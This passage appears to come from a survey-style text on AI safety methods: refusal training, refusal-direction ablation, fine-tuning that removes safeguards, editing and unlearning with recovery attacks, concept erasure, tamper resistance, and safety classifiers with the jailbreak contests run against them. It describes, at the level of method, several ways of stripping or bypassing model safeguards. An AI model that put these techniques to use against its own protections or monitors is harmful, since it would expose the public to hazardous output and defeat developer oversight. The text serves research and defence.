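The theorem covers data with some noise in the labels, and models that fit the data more closely than the noise justifies. It leaves out constant factors, and real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so 154 million isn't a target to aim for. Having enough parameters also doesn't by itself make a network smooth. But the result helps explain why robust networks are large and why Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks learned nothing.

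In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) made pictures by changing random noise until a network classified each one as a cat with at least 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which those pictures varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 20 at most.

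Most of what the network confidently calls a cat looks like noise to a person, and these false cats nearly fill the space of possible pictures. In a simplified model where the cats fill d of the D directions, the squared distance from a random picture to the nearest "cat" is roughly

(D − d)/6,

plus a term that depends on how widely the cats are spread. It falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d is close to D. Two random pictures are about 512 apart by the same measure, so every picture has a "cat" unusually close by.

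Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such directions, but even the most robust had far more than real photographs do. This correlation doesn't prove that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust. But the results suggest that adversarial training has corrected only a small part of the difference between what networks and people count as a cat.

### Guarantees for pictures

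All the robust accuracies so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the classifier's answer. One leading method is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each one and returns the most common label. This is similar to the noise-averaging defence against backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed.

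Suppose the noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies of picture x "cat". An attacker adds a change η of length r (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values). This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a distance r without changing its shape. The defender wants to know how far the share of "cat" labels can fall.

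The worst possible classifier for the defender has a flat boundary at a right angle to the attacker's change, with all the "cat" labels on the side the cloud is moving away from. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.) For a share p of the original cloud to be on that side, the boundary must be a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the centre. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. When the cloud moves by r, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead of the new centre, and the share of "cat" labels is

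Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

"Cat" remains the most common label as long as this is more than one half, which is true whenever

r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With noise of 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the guaranteed radius is

0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

No change shorter than 0.64 can alter the answer. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the usual 8/255 gives a length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over those values, alters each by only about 2.9/255. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a larger picture, it alters each by less than half the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

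Noise of 0.5 hides much of the detail in a picture, so the classifier has to train on noisy pictures and still loses accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures against changes of length up to 0.5. The classifier also has to label thousands of noisy copies of each picture to estimate p, and the guarantee holds only at that estimate's confidence level.

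Other methods calculate the range of outputs that any permitted change could produce. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network built with one of these methods. Its designers proved that at least 32.24% of its answers are correct whatever the attacker does within the limit, and the best known attack leaves 32.64% correct. A better attack could therefore lower that figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. This guarantee comes with low accuracy on ordinary pictures, of which the network classifies only 44.73% correctly.

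### Why the guarantees don't carry over to text

A certificate needs a limit on what the attacker may change, and text has no obvious one. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can cause large and unpredictable changes in a model's behaviour. An attacker can also rewrite a whole request and keep its meaning, so a proof that covers any five changed words would leave out most jailbreaks, which are paragraphs long.

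Smoothing is also hard to apply to a language model's output. Smoothing counts how often each label appears, but a language model can answer a question well in so many ways that it may never give the same answer twice. Someone would first have to sort the answers into "harmful" and "harmless", and the certificate would be only as reliable as that sorting.

Aounon Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, which gives a narrower guarantee, against an attacker who adds a string of limited length to the end of a harmful request. The defender removes the last token, then the last two, and so on, and runs a safety check on each shortened version. One of these versions is the original request, so the defence always catches the attack if the check would catch that request on its own. Against a string of up to 20 tokens, this takes 20 extra checks. But if the attacker can insert five tokens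 anywhere in a 50-token message, the defender must check over two million versions. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.

### How language models learn to refuse

Without certificates, developers of language models rely on examples. They add harmful requests to the post-training data, with refusals as the ideal answers, and preference pairs in which the refusal is the better answer. If the request is x and the refusal consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training on the ideal answers minimises

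−Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Each term in the loss trains the model to predict the next token of a refusal that has already begun, so the loss does not train it to stop once it has started giving a harmful answer.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that their predictions on harmful answers differed mostly in the first few tokens. Training can achieve most of its aim by changing those tokens, because even a model without safety training tends to finish a refusal once the first words are in place, having seen refusals continue that way in its pretraining data. An attacker who gets the model past the first few tokens, for instance through a service that lets users choose how the answer begins, therefore faces a model much closer to the unprotected one.

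To make safety training less shallow, researchers trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which teaches it to stop partway. The model became more resistant to several kinds of attack, so the shallowness comes partly from how developers choose training examples.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found another kind of shallowness in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, where refusal depended largely on a single direction in each model's activations. They found this direction by subtracting the model's average activations over harmless requests from its average over harmful ones. When they removed it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while most of their other abilities hardly changed. Adding it made the models refuse harmless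 requests.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Tom Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), found several independent directions that control refusal. This doesn't help the defender much, because anyone who has the weights can still turn off the refusals without retraining the model, and the model's knowledge of the forbidden subject remains intact.

### Training on the activations

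Circuit breakers are an attempt to go deeper. Andy Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a model to lose its way when it begins to produce something harmful. They kept a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and used two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. If h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and the new model, the training minimises

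a × max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful text + b × ‖h_old − h_new‖ on harmless text.

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from the ones that used to produce the harmful answer. The second term keeps everything else as it was. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two terms, which shifts during training. After this training, a model that has started a harmful answer tends to break off or produce nonsense.

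In theory this should work however the attacker words the request, because the training acts on the harmful answer. It did well in its designers' tests, but it failed on every test case under the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. The training can only change the activations that its harmful examples produce, so an attacker can look for a way to get the same information through different activations.

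Another approach is to bring the min-max objective to language models. Doing this with text is very expensive. If a developer used the GCG attack, at 256,000 queries for each string, one round of attacks on 10,000 harmful requests would take 2.56 billion queries, and the attacks would be out of date as soon as the weights changed. Latent adversarial training avoids the search for words by attacking the activations directly:

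min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ e of J(θ, h(x) + δ, y)].

Here h(x) stands for the activations at some layer, δ is the attacker's change to them and y is the safe answer. Activations vary smoothly, as pixels do, so a few gradient steps find a damaging δ. In a 2024 paper, Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues reported that this method made models more resistant to jailbreaks than an earlier method that trained against text attacks, and used orders of magnitude less computing. It also helped remove backdoors whose triggers the trainer didn't know, which would be useful to a developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find it.

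The weak point is e, the limit the developer sets on changes to the activations. For pictures, the developer limits how much the pixels can change, and the attacker changes those same pixels. With text, the attacker changes the words instead of the activations, and a clever paragraph may move the activations much further than e. Some of the changes used in training may also be impossible to produce with any text, so learning to resist them would waste part of the model's capacity.

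### Whether longer reasoning helps

Recent models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers can train them to check a request against written safety rules in this reasoning, and a longer chain gives the model more chance to notice a trick. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect of longer reasoning in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. In many of their tests, the share of attacks that worked fell towards zero as the models used more computation for each answer, although nobody had trained the models against those attacks.

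More reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous, because an attacker could find a wording that the rules seemed to allow. Some attacks also targeted the reasoning, by getting the model to think less or to waste effort.

Other researchers have found cases where longer reasoning makes a model easier to attack. Tong Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, point out that the earlier result assumes the attacker can't see the reasoning. If the attacker can see it, a longer chain gives the model more chances to write something harmful there, and robustness falls. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack that puts a long, harmless puzzle before the harmful request. After the model works through the puzzle, its internal signal to refuse is weaker.

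Longer reasoning probably helps a developer who hides the chain of thought and has clear rules. Unlike with refusal training, the developer can increase the amount of reasoning for risky requests without retraining the model. But every extra token adds expense and delay, for harmless requests as well as hostile ones.

### How little fine-tuning removes refusals

The training discussed so far has to resist an attacker who can only send text. An attacker who can train the model further has a much easier task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, with ten harmful training examples and for less than 20 cents. Harmless training data also weakened the model's refusals, though less. A customer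 who fine-tunes a model to write better sales letters may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

Microsoft researchers (2026) needed only one fairly mild prompt, about fake news, to undo the safety training of 15 open-weight models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained the models on it using a reinforcement-learning method that developers normally use to improve a model's behaviour, but reversed the scoring so that it favoured compliance over refusal.

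The attack uses one prompt, but the model learns from many scored answers to it. More importantly, the effect spread beyond the prompt's subject. In the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS, willingness to answer increased in every category of harm in the benchmark, although the prompt mentioned no violence or crime. This would be expected if refusals on many subjects depend on a few shared directions in the activations, as Arditi and Wollschläger found. The method also worked with ten prompts on a safety-tuned version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1.

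Microsoft still considers safety training useful because it reduces harmful output in many real deployments. It recommends testing a model's safety as well as its capabilities every time someone adapts it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can also check customers' training data and refuse to run a model that fails the tests.

The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it. Some researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive this kind of tampering. Others try to remove the dangerous knowledge, so that a model without refusals can provide less of it.

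## Editing and removing knowledge from the weights

Developers use model editing for single facts, such as a leaked home address or a falsehood that an attacker planted in the training data. They use unlearning for whole subjects, such as the parts of virology that would help someone make a weapon. Both methods do well in ordinary tests, but attackers have usually been able to recover the supposedly removed information.

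### Following one fact through an edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME works on the part of a layer that processes the information at each token. This part turns the activations into a list of numbers k, then multiplies k by a matrix of weights W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which k is a key that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle in Seattle, and the result v = Wk is a value that holds the model's information about that subject.

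"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses a procedure called causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a factual prompt and recorded its activations. They ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, and a third time with the noise but with some of the original activations restored. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations of a single middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

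Moving the Space Needle to Paris then takes three steps:

1. Find the key k\*. Run the model on "Space Needle" after various random snippets of text and average the keys at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value v\*. Search for an output of the layer that makes the model name Paris as the city, while changing its other predictions about the Space Needle as little as possible.
3. Change the weights so that k\* retrieves v\*:

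W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The matrix C describes how keys vary together in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank one" means. When W_new multiplies k\*, the fraction cancels and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the layer now returns exactly the new value. Every other key k receives a share of the same change, equal to

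(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Suppose keys have only two numbers, C is the identity matrix (so it drops out) and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. Real keys have thousands of numbers and most pairs overlap much less, but an edit can still affect other subjects.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, where the edit has to override what the model learned in training. After the edit, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it assigned the higher probability to the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. However, the edit works in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still output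 it when prompted for a landmark in Seattle, because the model stores that association separately.

### Thousands of edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. Let K₀ and M₀ be the keys and values already in the layer, and K₁ and M₁ the new ones. MEMIT looks for the weights that minimise

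‖W_new K₀ − M₀‖² + ‖W_new K₁ − M₁‖².

ROME insists on the exact new value, while MEMIT accepts a small error in each so that they all fit. The solution is

W_new = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where R = M₁ − WK₁ is the gap between the new values and what the layer returns now. C₀ does the same job as C in ROME, and the developer can scale it up to protect old knowledge more strongly.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses six layers. The first supplies a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the activations after editing each layer, since every edit affects the layers above it. The table shows the results of inserting 10,000 false facts into GPT-J.

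| Method | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's results are what a coin toss would give. Fine-tuning taught the new facts but left the model producing repetitive text.

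### Related facts and accumulated damage

These tests check the edited fact, rewordings of it and a few similar subjects. But an edit that places Rome in France should also place the Colosseum there. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences with ROME, MEMIT and an older method. They used only edits that had worked and follow-up questions whose original facts the model could already recall. Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Telling the model "Imagine that…" followed by the new fact worked better than editing its weights, by 29 points on average in one model. After an attempt to remove a fact, the model's answers to related questions may therefore still draw on it.

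Damage also builds up over many edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact at a time. With ROME, the models slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit disabled the model. Such edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Models edited with MEMIT went through the same two phases.

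A third finding is that causal tracing, which is used to locate facts within a model, is a poor guide to which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. Edits to early and middle layers worked well even for facts that tracing located elsewhere. A security team that has traced a dangerous fact to one layer therefore hasn't learned where to edit it. The result also suggests that an edit can override a fact without erasing it.

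### Recovering deleted facts

Patil, Hase and Bansal (*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, 2023) tested whether an override is enough to stop an attacker. They used ROME and similar methods to stop GPT-J from giving particular answers, then tried to recover those answers. They counted an attack as successful if the right answer was among 20 candidates. This is a sensible standard for private data, because someone who wants to harass a person can write to 20 possible addresses.

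An attacker with the weights recovered 38% of the deleted answers by reading the middle layers with the logit lens. The edit had changed the model's final output, but traces of the answer remained in the activations of earlier layers. An attacker who could only send prompts recovered 29% by rewording the question many times.

Patil and colleagues then extended the edit to also delete the answer from the middle layers, which cut the success rate of the logit-lens attack from 38% to 2.4%. The defence was less effective against attacks it was not designed for. Training on reworded questions did not stop the rewording attack unless the edit was so aggressive that it damaged other knowledge.

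### Editing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on methods that hold up over long runs of edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods deteriorated badly over 4,000 edits to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In *HiEdit*'s (2026) tests, several older methods scored close to zero after 8,000 edits, while the new method kept most general abilities near their original level after 10,000 and still performed well at 20,000. But every method that *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested on long runs of edits eventually declined, at different rates.

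The usual tests of an edit can also miss severe damage to the model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and editing method. In three of the combinations, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to the level of guessing, while tests of the edits themselves still showed complete success. One of the three used AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect unrelated knowledge.

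Anand also found that editing could make a model worse at handling conflicting documents, even when its MMLU score did not change. When each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, the model's accuracy on unedited facts fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after. The test is harsher than normal use, because every question came with misleading documents, and the size of the effect varied a lot in a second model. But the result suggests that correcting a model's facts may make it easier to deceive with planted text. After a batch of edits, it would be prudent to repeat prompt-injection tests as well as benchmarks such as MMLU.

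### Unlearning a dangerous subject

A developer can't list every fact that would help someone make a biological weapon, so unlearning works from a collection of hazardous text instead. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced a widely used method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They choose a random direction u in the activations and train a few layers of the model to minimise

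‖h_new − c·u‖² on hazardous text + a × ‖h_new − h_old‖² on harmless text.

The notation is the same as for circuit breakers, and the second term again limits changes to the activations on harmless text. The first term, in which c is a large number, pushes the activations on all hazardous text towards the same meaningless pattern, which gives the later layers little useful information.

Li and colleagues measured the result with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test. *ICCU* (2026), which presents a newer unlearning method, reports that the test has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It is a proxy because the questions cover knowledge close to weapons work without giving instructions for it. Each question has four choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers use MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects,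 to check whether unlearning has damaged a model's other knowledge. RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from about 64% to 31%, and its MMLU score by about one point.

A low score on WMDP doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it but can't use it when asked in the usual way. *REBEL* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for prompts, run against unlearned models that scored near 25% on a sample of 100 biology questions. The search found prompts that drew out knowledge the models had supposedly lost.

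### Hiding and removing

If an attacker can restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove with much less effort than it would take to teach it to a model that never had it, the developer has only hidden it.

Jakub Łucki and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of test to RMU in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. In one attack, they removed certain directions from the activations, much as Arditi and colleagues had done to switch off refusals. In another, they fine-tuned the model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject. Those examples can't teach virology, so whatever knowledge of virology the model regained must already have been in its weights.

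Results from fine-tuning on the hazardous subject itself are harder to interpret, because the model may be learning the material from scratch. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by giving the attacker some of the removed facts and testing the model on other removed facts that could not be inferred from them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a simpler relearning test on NPO, an unlearning method that trains the model against its own hazardous answers.

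| Test | Attacker's effort | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues, on RMU | Removing directions from the activations, with no training | All of the lost accuracy in biology (64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning) |
| Łucki and colleagues, on RMU | Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | Most of the hazardous abilities |
| Deeb and Roger, on several methods | Fine-tuning on some of the removed facts | 88% of the original accuracy on the other facts |
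| *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, on NPO | Three passes over samples of the hazardous text | Accuracy in biology rose from 26% to 51% |

Deeb and Roger's 88% is a share of the original accuracy, not of the accuracy lost. If a model scored 60% before unlearning and 25% after, returning to 88% of its original score would recover about four-fifths of the lost accuracy. The NPO model recovered about two-thirds, assuming it started near the 64.4% in the first row. In a broader set of tampering tests, Zora Che and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

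The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a side effect that also suggests that unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it. In some unlearned models, words from the hazardous text act like a backdoor trigger, so a harmless question containing one of them gets a worse answer. For example, a biology student might get poor answers to ordinary questions that mention a particular virus.

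Papers on newer methods report better results, but often against weak attacks. In the tests for *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), a score for the quality of unlearning fell only from 7.01 to 6.56 when an attacker fine-tuned the model on 15 samples. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes a stronger attack that trained on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP and tried a range of learning rates. None of the well-known unlearning methods it compared prevented relearning. Some of this was probably new learning, since the attack could continue until the model passed 60%, well above the 51% it scored before unlearning. The difference matters to researchers studying what unlearning did, but not to an attacker who only wants a capable model.

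### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate one that had never been trained on it. No unlearning method could have a better target. The model learned to behave like its target, but a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back because the underlying ability was still in its weights.

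They then used distillation, training a new model from random weights to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model learned the behaviour but not the knowledge still hidden in the unlearned model, because the outputs never included it. Retraining the new model to recover that knowledge was much harder.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model and training that copy to imitate the original. More noise destroys more hidden knowledge, but repairing the copy then takes more training. At the strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80% as much computing. The method also improved robustness on WMDP. But distillation at this strength comes close to repeating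 pretraining, so it is barely a post-hoc defence. A developer who can still repeat pretraining might prefer to filter out the hazardous text beforehand.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

Developers of image generators use similar methods to erase a concept, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a celebrity's face. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced one of the early methods in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). If ε(x, c) is the original model's prediction of the noise in picture x with caption c, and ε(x) is its prediction without a caption, the new model learns to predict

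ε(x) − s × [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

whenever the caption names the concept. The bracket is the direction in which the caption pulls the picture, so the new model moves the opposite way, with a strength s that the developer chooses.

This changes what the model does with a particular caption, but other captions may still produce the erased concept. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that prompts with a related meaning but different words can bring an erased concept back. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) proposes erasing a concept through many varied descriptions instead of one keyword, and reports that this makes the concept harder to recover. If developers broaden the erasure further by training on example pictures, as some do, the model may also lose the ability to generate unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

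A text-to-image generator turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers before using it. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Minh Pham and colleagues (2023) searched for a list that matches no real word but makes the model draw an erased concept. They succeeded against every erasure method they examined, without changing the model's weights. This is strong evidence that these methods fail as safeguards, but weaker evidence that the concept was still in the weights, because people also use this technique to teach generators new subjects from a few pictures.

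Later researchers have therefore looked for other evidence. In *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?*, Kevin Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between methods that only stop the caption from guiding the model to a concept and methods that make the model less likely to draw it at all. They use several independent probes to tell the two kinds apart. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to audit erasure.

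*VisualErase* (2026) uses edited pictures, not just captions, to remove a concept from an image generator. It edits the concept out of each picture while keeping everything else, then trains the generator to steer towards the edited version when it would have drawn the original. The most successful of seven attacks meant to recover the concept worked 0% of the time for artistic styles, 8% for celebrities and 0.1% for nudity. These are the best results in this section, but they come from the method's designers. Attack success rates near zero had also been reported for most of the twelve language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

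### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* with a method called TAR, which applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights. Instead of generating hostile inputs, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model:

1. Start with a model that already has a safeguard, such as unlearned biology.
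2. Make a temporary copy and fine-tune it on hazardous text, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how far the safeguard has failed in the copy.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage next time, and so that the model still does well on harmless text.
5. Discard the copy and repeat with a different attack.

In symbols, the training looks for

min over θ of the average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + b × L_useful(θ),

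where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, L_safe is large when the safeguard has failed, and L_useful is the error on harmless text. Calculating exactly how every original weight affects the end of a long attack would take too much memory. TAR uses a shortcut, computing the correction at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones. Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, at some cost to the model's general ability.

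Later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues retested TAR and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or different training settings, could defeat a safeguard that had seemed durable. The developer can simulate only some of the ways to fine-tune a model, while an attacker can try many settings on their own computer without anyone noticing the failed attempts.

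The newest results mostly agree. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to researchers each choosing their own attacks and measures, which made their results impossible to compare. It provides a common test with nine tampering attacks and applies it to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

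*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* claims to prevent the relearning that undid NPO by leaving the weights on a plateau where further training makes little progress. This defence deserves the same suspicion as obfuscated gradients in image classifiers, because an attacker with the weights can shift or rescale them before training.

No safeguard in the weights can stop an attacker with enough hazardous text and computing power from teaching the model the subject again. At best, tamper resistance can make this take as much data and computing power as teaching a model that never learned the subject. Most methods are far from that, as shown by the attacks that needed only ten examples or 16 steps.

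## Adding filters around the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps the weights from attackers, so they can't remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. The company also sees every request and answer, and can check both with safety classifiers. These filters leave the model's weights unchanged, so the company can add or update them without retraining the model.

### The path of a request

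The details differ between models, but a request to one of Anthropic's recent Claude models goes through roughly these steps:

1. Before the model answers, a classifier checks the request. On Claude Fable 5 the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can therefore trigger a block with text they didn't write, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains.
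2. While the model works, a probe scores its activations. Claude Opus 5 runs a probe on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.
3. The second model judges the request and the answer together. It can stop an answer partway through.
4. If a check fails, the system refuses or hands the request to a weaker model. Fable 5 sends biology questions to Opus 5 and hacking questions to Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

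The hand-over makes a false positive less disruptive, because the user usually still gets an answer. Businesses that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up the hand-over themselves.

### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such filters. Training starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list needs to include permitted categories because without them the classifier tends to block anything that mentions chemistry.

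A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Programs translate these examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks, and contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. Finally, Sharma and colleagues fine-tune one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers.

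The answer classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. At each token t it estimates the probability p_t that the complete answer will be harmful, and its training minimises

λ × (next-token error) + Σₜ (error of p_t against the label of the whole answer).

The first term keeps the classifier working as a language model, which helps it generalise. Later in training, Sharma and colleagues replace p_t with the highest estimate so far, because the system can't take back text the user has already seen.

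When a new threat appears, the developer can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. But the classifier covers only the subjects in its rules. The evaluation firm Vals tested whether leading models would help with military targeting. No blocking classifier stopped any of its requests, and the only refusals came from the models themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* (2026).

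### The 2025 system and the contest that broke it

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

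The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for practical use. One reported attack seemed to succeed because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered. Testers should therefore attack the complete system as well as the classifier.

An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, in which the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the cost of computing by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

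These attacks were fixed in advance, so in February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the filtered model. The 339 participants had a week to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and they worked for about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

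The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal could find this out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker can take longer than a week.

### A cheap probe and a second opinion

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer text and have the model put them together. They could also have the model disguise its answer, so that a classifier that saw only the answer did not flag it. Both attacks make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The difference suggests that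 someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

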